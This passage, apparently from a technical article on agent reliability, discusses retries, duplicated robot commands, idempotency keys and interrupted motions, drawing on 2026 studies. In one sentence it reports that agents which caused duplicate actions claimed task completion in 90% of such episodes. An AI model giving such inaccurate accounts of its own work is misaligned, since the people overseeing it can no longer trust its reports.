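Repeated runs help engineers detect effects that occur only sometimes. If the cup falls in all five runs with `find_free_spot` and in none of five runs without it, the evidence that the call matters is strong. If the call made no difference, five falls and five deliveries would divide this way by chance only once in 252 times. But if a call raises the chance of a dropped cup from 10% to 20%, an engineer would need about 200 runs of each version, by the usual formula, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. On a real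 robot, that would mean about 60 dropped cups.

Removing a call also shortens the run, so every later call starts earlier. If a height reading keeps a Tello drone in the air, deleting it may let the program finish before the drone lands, making the reading seem unnecessary. Replacing the reading with a wait of the same length would show that the drone lands without it.

For these reasons, the change recorded during a single call is often better evidence on hardware than the difference between two complete runs. A 20-millimetre change in the distance between the fingers is far larger than normal sensor noise, and the engineer can see it without making the robot drop another cup.

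### Retries as unplanned replays

An agent replays a call whenever it tries again after an unclear result, such as a lost reply to `go_forward`.

The largest study of this problem so far used simulated office and business services. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, ran 25,930 episodes with nine models on tasks such as charging customers, sending emails and deploying software. The test system caused faults at chosen calls and kept its own record of every action that took effect, so it could count the duplicates.

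The rate of duplicates depended on the fault. When a request took effect but the reply got lost, the six strongest models produced duplicates in 0.5% of episodes, because they checked before trying again. When the request was still on its way and took effect 90 seconds later, they produced duplicates in 56% of episodes. When the network delivered a request twice, the figure was 74%. Kovalenko and Redchych cite the last two results together as a range of 56 to 74%, but when a request was delivered twice, the agent saw an ordinary success and had no reason to suspect a problem.

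Li also proves that checking alone can't solve the problem of the delayed request. Until a delayed request takes effect, the agent can't distinguish it from one that is lost for good. An agent that always finishes the task when the request is lost must send it again at some point, and if the original was only delayed and arrives after that, there is a duplicate.

Robots may have this problem often, because a motion takes time to start and finish. An agent that sends `go_forward`, gets a timeout and sees that the robot has not moved might resend the command just before the robot starts the first one. Waiting helps if the longest delay is short and known. In Li's tests with the 90-second delay, a policy that waited 120 seconds before checking succeeded without duplicates in 99% of episodes. With delays of up to two hours, waiting an hour raised success only to 84%. A robot's controller could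 limit the delay by discarding any command it has not started within, say, two seconds.

One of Li's smaller tests probably comes closest to directly measuring the effect of missing documentation. Li removed the statements about delayed or outdated readings from the tool descriptions but left the tools unchanged, and the share of episodes with duplicates rose from 22% to 34%. The removed statements described how reads behave rather than a side effect.

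Agents also rarely noticed the damage. In 90% of the episodes with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

### Idempotency keys

The usual remedy is an *idempotency key*, an identifier that the sender attaches to a request. The service records each key, and if the same key arrives again, it returns the original result without repeating the action.

When Li made every relevant tool accept a key, agents used one in 98% of episodes and the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. In the tests with delayed requests, none of the 432 retries with the original key produced a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent the first request without a key or changed the key for the retry. Generated robot code could easily make the second mistake:

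```python
for attempt in range(3):
    if go_forward(key=new_key()):
        break
```

If `go_forward` returns `False` after a timeout, the loop tries again with a new key, so the robot treats the retry as a new command. The program should create the key once, before the loop.

Software can also calculate the key instead of relying on the model. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) uses

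*k* = hash(agent, action type, arguments, time interval),

where the hash turns these values into a short identifier. This makes the key the same for a quick retry, but it fits poorly with relative motions. An agent that deliberately sends `go_forward` twice to travel two metres could produce the same key both times, and the robot would stop after one. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (2026) warns of the same risk for any action whose effects are meant to add up. A key for each intended step would avoid this, as long as the software that assigns the keys can tell a second step from a retry.

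Keys don't help the cup program, which sends every command once and drops the cup on the first attempt. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* notes more generally that searching for repeated calls misses harm that repetition didn't cause, and proposes comparing the state with the task instead.

### Acting on an unknown outcome

Trofimov and Novikov list eight ways in which an agent's actions can leave the outside world in a state that does not fit its task. Four of them can follow from a lost reply, depending on what the agent does next:

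| What the agent does | Anomaly | Possible result after a lost reply to `go_forward` |
|---|---|---|
| Sends the command again | Duplicated effect | The robot drives two metres instead of one |
| Assumes that it worked | Missing effect | The robot reaches for a cup that is still a metre too far away |
| Tries to undo it | Orphaned compensation | The robot backs up although it never moved forward |
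| Gives up | Residue | The robot stays a metre from where the next program expects it |

Trofimov and Novikov count an undo as an error if the agent did not know whether there was anything to undo, even if the robot happens to end up in the right place. An undo function that first checks whether the original command took effect avoids the problem. They also point out that a repeated call can have a different effect from the original. A repeated `pick`, for example, might grip the cup by its handle instead of its side.

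A key prevents the duplicate, but the agent may still not know what happened. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026) tested this by turning off only the step that works out the outcome after a crash. The system still suppressed duplicates but no longer resolved uncertain outcomes.

### Half-finished motions

Keys work best for actions that either happen completely or do not happen at all. A charge to a credit card is close to this, but a motion passes through every position in between. Suppose a person steps in front of the robot and `go_forward` stops after 40 centimetres. When the agent sends the command again with the same key, the controller has three options:

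- It can return the stored result, which leaves the robot at 40 centimetres.
- It can start again, which takes the robot to 1.4 metres if the path is clear.
- It can drive the remaining 60 centimetres, if it measured how far the robot had come.

Li's proof that keys are sufficient assumes that an interrupted batch continues from where it stopped. This is reasonable for a list of database rows, where the service can check which are missing, and it may work for `go_forward`. It makes less sense for a `pick` that knocked the cup over, because the rest of the motion was planned for a standing cup.

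A key only identifies the command, so the robot needs new measurements to decide what to do next. For instance, if the arm stopped while lowering a full cup, the software has to find out where the hand is and whether the cup is still upright before it moves the arm again. If the cup has tipped over, reversing the motion would not stand it up again.
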